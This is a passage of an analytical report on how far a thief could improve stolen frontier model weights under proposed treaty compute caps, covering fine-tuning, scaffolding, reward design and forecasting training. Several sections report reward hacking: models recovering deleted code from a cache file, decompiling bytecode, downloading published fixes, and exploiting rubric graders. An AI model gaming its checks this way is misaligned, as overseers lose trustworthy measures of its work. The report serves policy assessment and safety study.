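The same thing happened in law. Harvey (2025) reported that within a year seven newer models had outperformed its original system on Harvey's own benchmark, though they ran inside Harvey's software, which contributed to their scores. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that leading general models' scores on the benchmark rose from about 60% in the GPT-4o generation to 90% in the GPT-5 generation. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), which is about software for analyzing reports of political conflict, offers an explanation. General models now train on so much text that they learn a good deal of each specialty, so specialist pretraining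 adds less.

A model's size can matter as much as its age. Doll and colleagues continued pretraining eight Qwen models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on German medical text. An AI judge compared the answers of their 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with those of a model twice its size that had not received this training. Training raised the smaller model's score from 0.26 to 0.46, close to parity, which was the best result of its kind. The judge rated their largest model, with 8 billion parameters, slightly lower after training than before. They also cite an earlier study of Portuguese professional texts in which the advantage of specialist training grew with model size, up to 14 billion parameters. Neither result reliably predicts the gain for a model with 100 billion active parameters.

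Most of these comparisons set a small specialist against a large generalist, but a thief would be specializing the large generalist. The resulting model has a good chance of beating the source model in its chosen field. How long it stays ahead of the developer's newer models depends on the training data. A lead based on textbooks could disappear with the next release, but one based on secret test records should last longer because the developer can't get them from public text.

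### Forgetting and facts the model never learned

Training on new material can damage what a model already knows, because both rely on many of the same weights. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't. The model eventually learned about 95% of the new facts, but its accuracy on other facts it already knew fell about 15 points from a peak of 93%. Accuracy held steady when the team left out the unfamiliar facts, so the harm came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

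New facts did the most harm when they resembled old ones. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena was in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning a million facts about random codes did almost no damage. A state's records about people, ships and places would resemble the Bergadena example much more than the random codes. The team partly fixed the problem by penalizing the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy's predictions. This cut the loss to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts.

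Earlier results were less encouraging. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that models learned unfamiliar facts much more slowly than familiar ones and gave more false answers as they learned them. It concluded that models get most of their facts from pretraining and that fine-tuning teaches them to use those facts. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that mixing old facts back into the training data only partly prevented forgetting. A thief with a list of new facts may do better by letting the model look them up than by fine-tuning on them.

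Continued pretraining on large collections seems to do less harm. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found low to moderate forgetting. Larger models forgot less, and math specialists forgot more. Training on the company filings caused no measurable loss of general ability in models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) found that, in very small models, keeping some general text in the mix reduced forgetting and produced better specialists. A thief without the developer's pretraining data could use public web text instead, though this would take some extra compute.

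Preserving a specialist model's general ability is harder. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting* found that gains in the specialist field rarely carried over to other tasks. Park and colleagues' model averaged 64.0 on five general tests before specialist training, 63.0 after continued pretraining, 61.1 after fine-tuning, and 63.4 after the final stage. A stolen model that is already fully trained could also lose reasoning habits it learned through RL. FitzGerald and colleagues saw their model's reasoning deteriorate when they trained it in small batches, so a thief may have to follow specialist training with more RL.

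Assessors should also avoid mistaking an expert tone for expertise. In the German medical experiments, the AI judge's preferences reached 90% of their eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions took 3.5 billion. With so few models, the difference falls just short of statistical significance, but scores for individual qualities show a similar pattern. Clarity and helpfulness leveled off early, while factual accuracy kept improving.

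### The missing teacher

A thief who has copied the best model in the world has no stronger teacher to distill from until the developer releases a newer model, perhaps within months. The thief could then collect the new model's answers, unless the developer prevents it. Training on those answers would bring the stolen model closer to the newer one but is unlikely to make it better than the newer one. The thief can't collect answers from a model that the developer keeps in-house, such as Anthropic's Model 2, without breaking in again.

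A thief could fine-tune a stolen model on the outputs of another company's model in subjects where the other model is stronger, even if it is weaker elsewhere. For example, Harvey found in 2025 that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was excellent at legal drafting but struggled with rules of evidence such as hearsay, which other companies' models handled better. Human experts can also supply training data in subjects where the stolen model is weak, and Harvey calls such data a crucial part of its post-training. But experts work slowly and have to be good enough to improve on a frontier model.

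Even training on reasoning written by a larger model may not help. FitzGerald and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b write out reasoning for their entire training set, and every model they trained on that reasoning did worse than the same model trained without it. They suspect that simple questions and answers worked better because the goal was to add knowledge rather than improve reasoning.

Without a teacher, the thief can train the model on the model's own successful attempts. Harvey did something similar with GLM-5.2, training it on its most thorough attempts at the document review that precedes a company merger. The share of grading criteria it met rose from 46.1% to 60.1%, largely because it began delegating more of the reading to its sub-agents, which it was already able to do. Like RL, this method works only on tasks that the model sometimes solves and the thief can grade.

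## Estimating the gain from tools and scaffolding

GLM-5.2 got better at reviewing documents largely by delegating more of the reading to sub-agents, which it could do only because Harvey's software let it start them. Researchers often call this kind of scaffolding a harness, and it usually combines tools, memory, repeated attempts and teams of agents.

Tools let a model act on things outside its own text. With a command line, it can run a program and read any error message instead of guessing what the program would do. It can also build its own tools. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, describes Astra playing a maze game with guards. Astra wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against the game.

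Memory matters because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. On a long job, the software has to select what to keep. It can save the model's notes, search a log of everything that has happened, or have the model summarize older material (called compaction).

Repeated tries help when there is a way to pick out the correct answers. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a task that the model solves 10% of the time, 16 tries give an 81% chance. But if the software checks answers with a test that passes every correct answer and one in twenty wrong ones, then picks at random from those that pass, it ends up with a correct answer only about 63% of the time.

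The gain from tools and scaffolding overlaps with the gain from RL. If RL raises the success rate on a single try from 10% to 50%, that is a gain of 40 points. With 16 tries and a perfect checker, RL adds only 19 points, from 81% to nearly 100%. An assessor who adds the two gains together will overestimate the total.

In a team of agents, one copy of the model might plan a job, several others might do parts of it at the same time, and another might review the work. This saves time and limits how much text each copy has to read. However, a mistake in the plan affects every part, and a reviewer with the same weights may overlook the same problems. Computing power is the practical limit on all these methods. A million jobs of 500,000 tokens each would take the example model about 10^23 FLOP, as much as the strictest cap allows for training.

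### Why the caps leave scaffolding out

Adding tools and scaffolding changes no weights, so it does not count as training under the proposed caps. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires approval for the methods used in larger training runs, but it explicitly excludes "methods that do not change the parameters of a trained model, such as prompting". A state could therefore keep improving its scaffolding without reporting anything.

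The draft bans developing superintelligence "by any means", which could in principle include using a large team of agents, but it sets no numerical limit for inspectors to check.

Fine-tuning a model to use a new tool counts as training, and so does adjusting its weights while it works on a task. These runs can be small enough to stay below the reporting threshold.

### What happens when only the setup changes

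The largest recent gains are on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the model has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%.

The two setups differ mainly in memory. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compacts older material. ARC Prize tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. Its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard setup but never fell below 96.7% with the adapted one, even with reasoning turned off. The adapted runs also cost less at every level.

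Part of this gain comes from removing restrictions imposed by the test setup. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that an earlier OpenAI model scored just 7.8% in the official setup because the setup discarded its reasoning after every action. ARC Prize uses a minimal setup so that it can compare different companies' models on equal terms, but an assessor who treats the standard score as the limit of a source model's ability will underestimate the model. A thief could easily keep the reasoning, because anyone who runs the weights can see and store everything the model writes.

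Building a good setup doesn't require the developer's help either. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the makers of the open-source agent toolkit Strands Agents, describes running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with basic tools and a searchable log of every move. The model wrote 734 scripts across 25 games and scored 99.95%, compared with its official score of 30.16%. The two scores may not cover the same games, so the 70-point difference is only rough.

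On coding tasks, the choice among well-built setups matters much less. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three widely used coding tools: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. No tool was consistently best. They also repeated runs unchanged to measure how much scores vary by chance. On 45 hard tasks, switching tools changed about 13% of the outcomes, and so did rerunning the same setup.

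| Model and test | Lowest-scoring setup | Highest-scoring setup | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, ARC-AGI-3 games | 30.2% | 99.95% | about 70 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, ARC-AGI-3 | 49.8% | 97.5% | 48 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 70.3% | 100% | 30 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, coding | 70.1% | 79.3% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, coding | 93.1% | 95.1% | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, coding | 81.8% | 83.6% | 2 |

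The most likely explanation is that a model gains a lot when it first gets something essential, such as a usable memory, and little from further refinements. The 9-point gap for Qwen3.8-27B fits this explanation because it coincided with a basic fault in OpenCode, which did not continue answers cut off at the length limit. Liu and Han also cite a study in which one tool's score rose from 19.1% to 73.4% once it was fully connected to the test.

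Other studies report differences between these extremes. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a gain of 14 to 16 points for Grok 4 on coding tasks when it switched from a public setup to one built by its developer, xAI. *Mingbird* (2026) cites an experiment with five models and three setups on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, in which the choice of setup changed a model's score by up to 28 points. But many such comparisons run each setup only once, and Liu and Han cite a study in which ten identical runs differed by as much as 6 points. A reported gain of 3 points from better scaffolding may therefore be noise.

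The kind of task matters too. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently different setups rank the same models, and found agreement scores of 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, although the second figure is very uncertain. An assessor can't safely apply a gain measured on puzzle games to engineering work.

Tools can also raise a score without making the model better at the task. Liu and Han gave models web access in early runs, and in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts, the model downloaded the published fix for the bug it was supposed to repair. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

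### Compute-equivalent gain

A gain of 10 points on one test is hard to compare with 10 points on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. Suppose a model trained with C FLOP reaches a certain score after an enhancement, and an unenhanced model would need C′ FLOP of training to reach the same score. Then:

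compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

For example, researchers fine-tuned a small model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and math, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20 times.

Davidson and colleagues examined prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and some kinds of fine-tuning. Most of these enhancements had a gain above 5. For the example model, a gain of 5 would match 2.5×10^26 FLOP of original training, and a gain of 20 would match 10^27 FLOP, the loosest cap. These equivalences hold only for the task measured, because extra pretraining usually improves a model on all kinds of tasks, while a calculator helps only with arithmetic.

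The enhancements also took little training compute, and prompting and agent software took none. Teaching Toolformer to use its tools took about 0.1% of its original training compute. For the example model, the same share would be 5×10^22 FLOP, or half the strictest cap. Teaching a model to use a web browser took about 0.01%, which for the example model would be 5×10^21 FLOP, below the draft treaty's reporting threshold.

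Davidson and colleagues predicted that enhancements requiring little compute would keep improving models, and the ARC-AGI-3 results support this prediction. Their individual estimates are now less reliable because developers have since trained some of the enhancements into the weights. In 2023, prompting a model to think step by step improved results on many tests as much as increasing its training compute more than ninefold. A 2026 reasoning model does this without prompting, so the instruction adds little. Applying the 2023 figure to a stolen 2026 model would count the same improvement twice.

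The measure has also become harder to calculate. Calculating it requires a series of unenhanced models with known training compute, but developers now mix tool use into training and often keep their compute figures private. Nobody has published an estimate of how much more pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra would need to score 100% in the standard setup. Even in 2023, Davidson and colleagues had to rely on other people's experiments and were not highly confident in any single estimate.

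They also left open whether the gains shrink as models get stronger. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven setups. When 80% credit counted as a pass, stronger models' results varied less between setups (correlation −0.73). When only full credit counted, the correlation was +0.16, which is close to no relationship for ten models. Stronger models may need less help to get most of a task right, but the results don't show that this holds for completing it fully.

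### When scaffolding gives a thief a lead

A big gain from scaffolding does not put a stolen model ahead of its source. A thief who ran a copy of Opus 5 with the software from Strands Agents could cite a score 70 points above the official one. But that software is public, and Anthropic's customers can run it with the original model, so the copy would be no better than the source. A fair test compares the stolen model in the thief's best setup with the source model in the best setup its developer could use.

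Outsiders can be ahead of a developer for a while. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported that Poetiq, an outside firm, had scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2 at a cost of $30 per task, using software built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The best commercial model without such software, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task. Poetiq didn't need stolen weights, and a developer can quickly copy a published method.

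Private data gives a thief a more durable advantage, as it does in fine-tuning. Letting the stolen model search a state's records uses none of the training allowance and avoids the forgetting that fine-tuning can cause, but it helps only with questions the records cover.

Private tools can also improve a stolen model's results. If a navy has an accurate simulator of its own engines, the model can test a hundred repairs in it and keep the one that works. The source model, without access to the simulator, would have to choose a repair without testing it. The gain depends on the simulator's accuracy, so the assessor needs to know about the state's engineering as well as its AI.

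Having fewer restrictions is a weaker advantage for a thief, who can let agents work without asking for permission and spend far more on each task than a paying customer would. As with removing refusals, this can put the stolen model ahead of the public product but not the source model, because the developer can do the same in-house.

An assessor should therefore start by assuming that general-purpose scaffolding gives no lasting lead over the source model. Each private dataset or tool needs its own estimate, ideally from a trial in which the source model does similar tasks with and without comparable access.

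### Training a model inside its tools

Scaffolding and RL together can add more than either does alone, partly because scaffolding gives RL more to learn from. If a command line and a notes file raise the success rate on a type of task from 0.1% to 10%, the share of 16-attempt groups that are useful for training rises from 1.6% to 81%. The same compute cap would then allow about fifty times as many useful groups, if the attempts stayed the same length.

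RL with tools teaches the model when to search, what to write down and how to recover from a failed command, none of which it would learn without them. This makes each tool call more reliable, which matters most on jobs with many steps. Cursor trained Composer 2 inside its own product's tools to get this kind of benefit.

The same training can make a model depend on one setup. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on attempts from one coding tool scored as much as 29 points lower when run in another, while the original models' scores varied far less between tools. A thief who copies a model without the software it was trained in might therefore have to rebuild that software or retrain the model to avoid a similar loss.

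For a frontier model, that disadvantage may be small. On Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 in Anthropic's Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. The other two tools are public, so a thief with the weights of such a model probably wouldn't need Anthropic's software for coding.

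## Judging whether a task can be graded automatically

The RL estimates so far assume that something can reliably tell good attempts from bad ones. A program can do that for competition math and much of programming, but not for a briefing on a trade dispute or a ten-year plan for a power grid, and a state may want a stolen model for that sort of work. An assessor therefore has to ask where the scores would come from for each kind of task.

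### What a reward has to do

RL needs a reward that gives better attempts higher scores. A training run may need millions of scores, so each one has to arrive quickly and use few resources. The reward also has to be hard to earn without doing the task. Finally, the starting model has to earn it at least occasionally, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail.

The ratings below are rough judgments for a 2026 frontier model. In the security exercises, the model has to find a hidden string on a deliberately vulnerable machine, so a program can check the answer by comparing it with the correct string.

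| Task | Correct | Cheap | Fast | Hard to cheat | Sometimes earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes, with known answers or computer-checked proofs | Yes | Seconds to minutes | Mostly | Yes, often too easily |
| Coding | Mostly, but tests miss some faults | Yes | Seconds to hours | Only with monitoring | Yes |
| Security exercises | Yes, within the exercise | Fairly, but each needs its own isolated machines | Minutes to hours | Only if the isolation works | Often |
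| Report writing | Partly | Good graders cost more | Seconds to minutes | No | Yes, through partial credit |
| Long-term planning | Only with a realistic simulator or a known outcome | In a simulator | Minutes in a simulator, months or years in reality | Depends on the simulator | Sometimes |

Code is harder to grade automatically than mathematics because tests check only part of what a program should do. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) gives this as one reason RL helped less with code than with math. A faulty program can pass a short set of tests, and a correct one can fail over formatting or an unusual case. Tests also ignore qualities such as readability. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor had to add separate rewards for style and communication and watch for odd habits in the model, such as leaving long reasoning in code comments.

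Good tasks also become less useful as the model improves. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model came to solve most of its training problems, so the company selected and created harder ones during the run. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2.

### Rubrics and preference models

When no program can check the answer, another model can grade it against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria such as "names the drug's main side effect". The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats a program-checked answer as a rubric with a single criterion.

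Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on about 12,500 medical questions. They used either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a more accurate one, gpt-oss-120b, and had three frontier models recheck the results. With the weak grader, the three models unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With the better grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

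Accurate grading did not fix gaps in the rubrics. The frontier models chose the answers of the model trained with the better grader over the original model's on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but chose the original's on 78.4% when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to including something, and less than 9% to checking facts or penalizing unwanted content.

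A *preference model* learns from many human choices between pairs of answers and predicts how much people would like a new answer. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards from this kind of model with rewards from a program that checked math answers. Each time, the same 4-billion-parameter model was trained on 5,000 prompts.

| Training | Math test | Coding test | Open-ended conversation |
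|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Math problems, checked by a program | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Conversation prompts, scored by a preference model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training with the preference model raised the math score almost as much as training with the program, even though the preference model was never given a correct answer. Training with the program gave slightly better results on the hardest competition problems. Another AI model judged the conversations, but the preference-trained model also led on a second test that discounted length and formatting. These results suggest that preference models can grade well where people recognize a good answer, but they are much less useful for grading a plan whose flaws nobody would notice for years.

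### Simulators and delayed answers

A simulator can show the consequences of a plan in minutes. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) describes one in which a model buys stock for a produce wholesaler over 90 simulated days. Mistakes can take weeks of simulated time to show up, for example when customers who received less than they ordered start buying less. Only 3 of 16 frontier models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule, and all 16 trailed a scripted version of expert practice by more than $3,000 a quarter.

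The team then used RL on Qwen3.8-27B. Each attempt resumed a recorded quarter from a point between day 60 and day 85, and earned the reward if it ended with more profit than the recording. On a business that the model had not trained on, the number of quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from three of twelve to one of twelve. Average profit rose by $1,489 (standard error $1,133), which could be chance, and the model still lost about $4,500 a quarter. An earlier effort used a quicker reward for restocking single items well, but 90-day profit fell even as the daily scores rose.

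Real events can also supply the score if the training program waits for them. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes training a model to make predictions using only the information available at a given date. The later outcome determines the reward, so no person has to label anything.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, did this live for eight days with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Every day each model made four attempts at each of 500 questions about the next day, such as whether the high in Dallas would be 84 to 85°F. The reward was:

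reward = −(predicted probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A prediction of 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. About 36% of answers were still missing the next evening, so the team discarded those questions. Accuracy generally improved over the eight days, and the stated probabilities came closer to the real frequencies. The models could consult prediction markets, so they may partly have learned to find other people's forecasts.

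### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means raising the score without serving its purpose. Cursor documented cases of this with its model Composer 2.5. For each task, an agent deleted a feature from a working program, and the model had to rebuild it so that the original tests passed. In one task the model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside company's programming interface. Cursor caught these workarounds with monitoring software and reports that they became more sophisticated as the model improved. A thief who starts from a frontier model should therefore expect sophisticated workarounds from the beginning.

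When the grader is a model, the problem can get worse with more training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the grader's score into three parts:

score = true quality + the grader's biases + random error

Suppose a grader gives higher scores to attempts with tidy summaries. Early in training, some attempts are much better than others, so the best ones usually still score highest and RL reinforces real quality. Once the model has made the easy improvements, its attempts differ less in quality. A tidy summary may then determine which one scores highest, in which case RL reinforces tidy summaries. If the summaries replace something useful, quality falls while the score rises.

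In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge graded the model's answers to a separate medical test. The score it gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. On a science test, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much per token, so the team didn't use it to grade every attempt.

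The problem isn't specific to rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 study that found the same rise and fall with preference models.

Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick always worked. In the 8-billion-parameter model, this raised the average science score late in training from 50.4% to as much as 57.4%. The best score reached at any point rose much less, from 67.5% to 69.8%. A thief could also stop training near the peak, which avoids the decline but doesn't raise the peak. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a signal in the model's own probabilities roughly located the peak without a better judge.

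A thief could use the stolen model itself as the grader. Reading each attempt would add about a quarter to the compute, so the same cap would allow a fifth fewer attempts, which is a minor obstacle. The bigger concern is that the model may overlook its own mistakes. In Mahmoud and colleagues' better runs, a grader with 120 billion parameters checked a model with 7 billion. A thief who has stolen the best model available has no grader that much stronger than it.

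### The cost of slow feedback

Suppose each attempt must be tested in the real world, each test takes a week, and a state can run 100 tests at once. In a year it gets 52 × 100 = 5,200 scores.

The cap of 10^23 FLOP allows the example model about 6 million short attempts or 250,000 long ones. At 5,200 scores a year, scoring them all would take more than 1,100 years for short attempts and 48 years for long ones. A year of long attempts would use only about 2×10^21 FLOP, which is 2% of the cap and below the draft treaty's reporting threshold.

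Even modest academic experiments use far more scores. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained models on math for 200 steps with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts per problem, 1.6 million attempts in all. At 100 scores a week, the slow trials would need about 315 years to score that many. Each week's scores would cover only six tasks at 16 attempts each, and a model updated weekly would change 52 times a year, compared with 10,400 training steps for DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

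With 100 trials running at once, a state could score 250,000 attempts in a year only if each trial took no more than three and a half hours. Scoring 6 million would require each trial to take less than nine minutes.

This arithmetic applies less to forecasting because a prediction usually doesn't change the event, so one outcome can score any number of predictions. A model still learns less from a thousand predictions about one election than from predictions about a thousand elections. Using past events removes the wait for outcomes. Han and colleagues cite a project that trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 110,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. However, a recently trained model's training data may already include the outcomes of old events. Outcomes can't be reused this way for engineering designs, because testing one turbine blade reveals little about a different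 one.

### Does training on math and code carry over?

The evidence is mixed on whether RL on math and code also improves judgment in other areas. If it does, a thief could avoid the grading problem by training only on tasks that a program can check.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model only on math. Its average on four tests that need little reasoning rose from 45.7 to 53.2, and its coding score rose from 29.7 to 40.6. But about 60% of the gain on the four tests came from one test of conversational question answering, on which the original model scored 10. Learning to answer in the expected format could explain much of that gain. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also found transfer between fields, with improvements in 9 of 12 pairings.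 Training on math helped other fields the most.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, found almost no transfer to the fields that matter most here. They compared 18 public models with their pre-RL versions. Models trained on math, code or both gained 11 points on math and 6 on code, but lost 0.27 points on a group of mainly legal, financial and medical tests. In a controlled experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RL on either math or code lowered scores on those tests. Results conflict even for coding. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that math training often made models worse at coding, while in Yin and colleagues' experiment the coding score rose by 24 points.

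The starting model seems to explain some of the disagreement. Cheng and colleagues used math problems from Huan and colleagues' project to train both a Qwen and a Gemma model:

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Tool use | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
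| Following instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

The Gemma model had already been post-trained, as a finished stolen model would have been, and it got worse at three of these four tasks. The Qwen model had only been pretrained.

*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile the findings. After RL on artificial tasks, a model applied broad strategies to math, such as looking for a problem's structure, but it needed practice in math to use them well. By analogy, a model trained on proofs might organize a legal argument better without being able to identify which precedents would persuade a court.

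Most of these tests, even those in law and medicine, have known answers, so they are weak evidence of judgment. Yin and colleagues' conversation test comes closer to measuring it. Math training raised the score on that test from 4.3 to 29.9, and a model from another project, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, reached only 30.3. A 2026 source model probably already has most of any skill that carries over from such training, so repeating the training would probably add little.

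### When the grader is the limit

For math and code, scores are plentiful, so either the cap or the supply of good tasks sets the limit.

The grader, rather than the compute cap, limits how much the model can improve when the state can't get trustworthy scores for as many attempts as the cap allows. The same is true when the model's real quality peaks before the compute runs out, or when the model never earns the reward. An assessor can check for a peak by having human experts, or a stronger model not used in the training, compare versions saved at different times.

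In such cases, changing the cap may not affect what the thief can achieve. If each trial takes a week and only 100 can run at a time, the thief gets the same number of scores whether the cap is 10^22, 10^23 or 10^25 FLOP.

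## Feedback for strategic, military and biological tasks

A government that stole a frontier model might want help with foreign policy, military planning or laboratory science more than with competition math. Each of these fields includes some tasks that a program can score in seconds and others that nobody can score for years, if ever.

### Forecasting events

Intelligence analysts spend much of their time forecasting events, and the outcomes eventually prove them right or wrong. To train a model to forecast without waiting for outcomes, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used past events that the model had probably not read about. They turned about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 questions with short answers, such as who would become a country's next prime minister. One AI model wrote the questions, and another discarded unclear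 ones and removed hints to the answers. More than 40% of the selected questions had contained the answer, and training on questions with the hints left in made a model worse at forecasting. Training on the cleaned set made an 8-billion-parameter model competitive with much larger ones.

In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model with 12 billion active parameters, to forecast 1,028 past events from the prediction market Polymarket. The model did its own research in a news archive that ended on the date of each forecast, and it forecast the same event on several dates. Its accuracy on 230 later events rose from 41.6% to 50.5%, about level with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With only one date per event, it reached 47.2%. The market's traders still did better. The paper also found that dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO normally does, made the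 model's probabilities too extreme, although its top choice was right about as often.

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes a similar result with more questions. Mantic, a forecasting company, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on roughly 10,000 questions about whether an event would happen by a given date. On a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and did not improve with further training.

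Both models started out weaker than the best available and ended up roughly level with them. A thief would start with one of the best models, and these experiments don't show how much the same training would improve it.

Claims of beating frontier models also need checking against simple baselines. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Qwen model with 3 billion active parameters finished ahead of four frontier models after training on 2,113 Polymarket questions. The models were compared by Brier score, which averages the squared penalty described earlier, so lower is better. The trained model scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, but none of the five models beat the 0.250 that comes from answering 50% every time. The market's own prices scored 0.189. The questions were hard ones on which traders had not reached a clear view, and the models could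 not see the market price.

Training of this kind uses very little compute. Afifi and colleagues' run consisted of about 17,000 attempts of roughly 38,000 tokens each. Repeating it with the example model would take about 5×10^20 FLOP, or half a percent of the strictest cap. Eight attempts of that length at each of Chandak and colleagues' questions would use about an eighth of that cap.

A thief is more likely to run short of good questions, because a single outcome reveals little about the quality of a forecast. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% beats a forecast of 60% by only 0.01 in average squared error, and does worse whenever the event fails to happen. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 660 such questions. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used 100,000 questions, but 90,000 of them were synthetic.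 Its best system made $52 in simulated bets, a return of 10%.

Live tournaments are better evidence of forecasting skill than old questions because the answers can't leak. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems are statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The human predictions date from 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

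### Policy choices and written assessments

A leader choosing a policy needs conditional forecasts, such as whether a rival would withdraw if the state imposed sanctions. If the state chooses a blockade instead, nobody learns whether the sanctions forecast was right, so nobody can score it.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute is now studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which is impossible in a real crisis. Alexander accepts that the real world is harder to forecast than the game but thinks the difference in performance between ordinary and conditional questions may be similar in both.

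Forecasters with a good record on ordinary questions may not predict unprecedented events as well. Alexander recalls that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters, human and AI, gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. Alexander counts this forecast among a series that underestimated AI progress.

Much intelligence work ends in a written assessment with an argument and a recommendation. Chandak and colleagues left out long forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. A state could use rubrics or a preference model, but these would mostly reward what its analysts already find convincing.

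### Negotiation and Diplomacy

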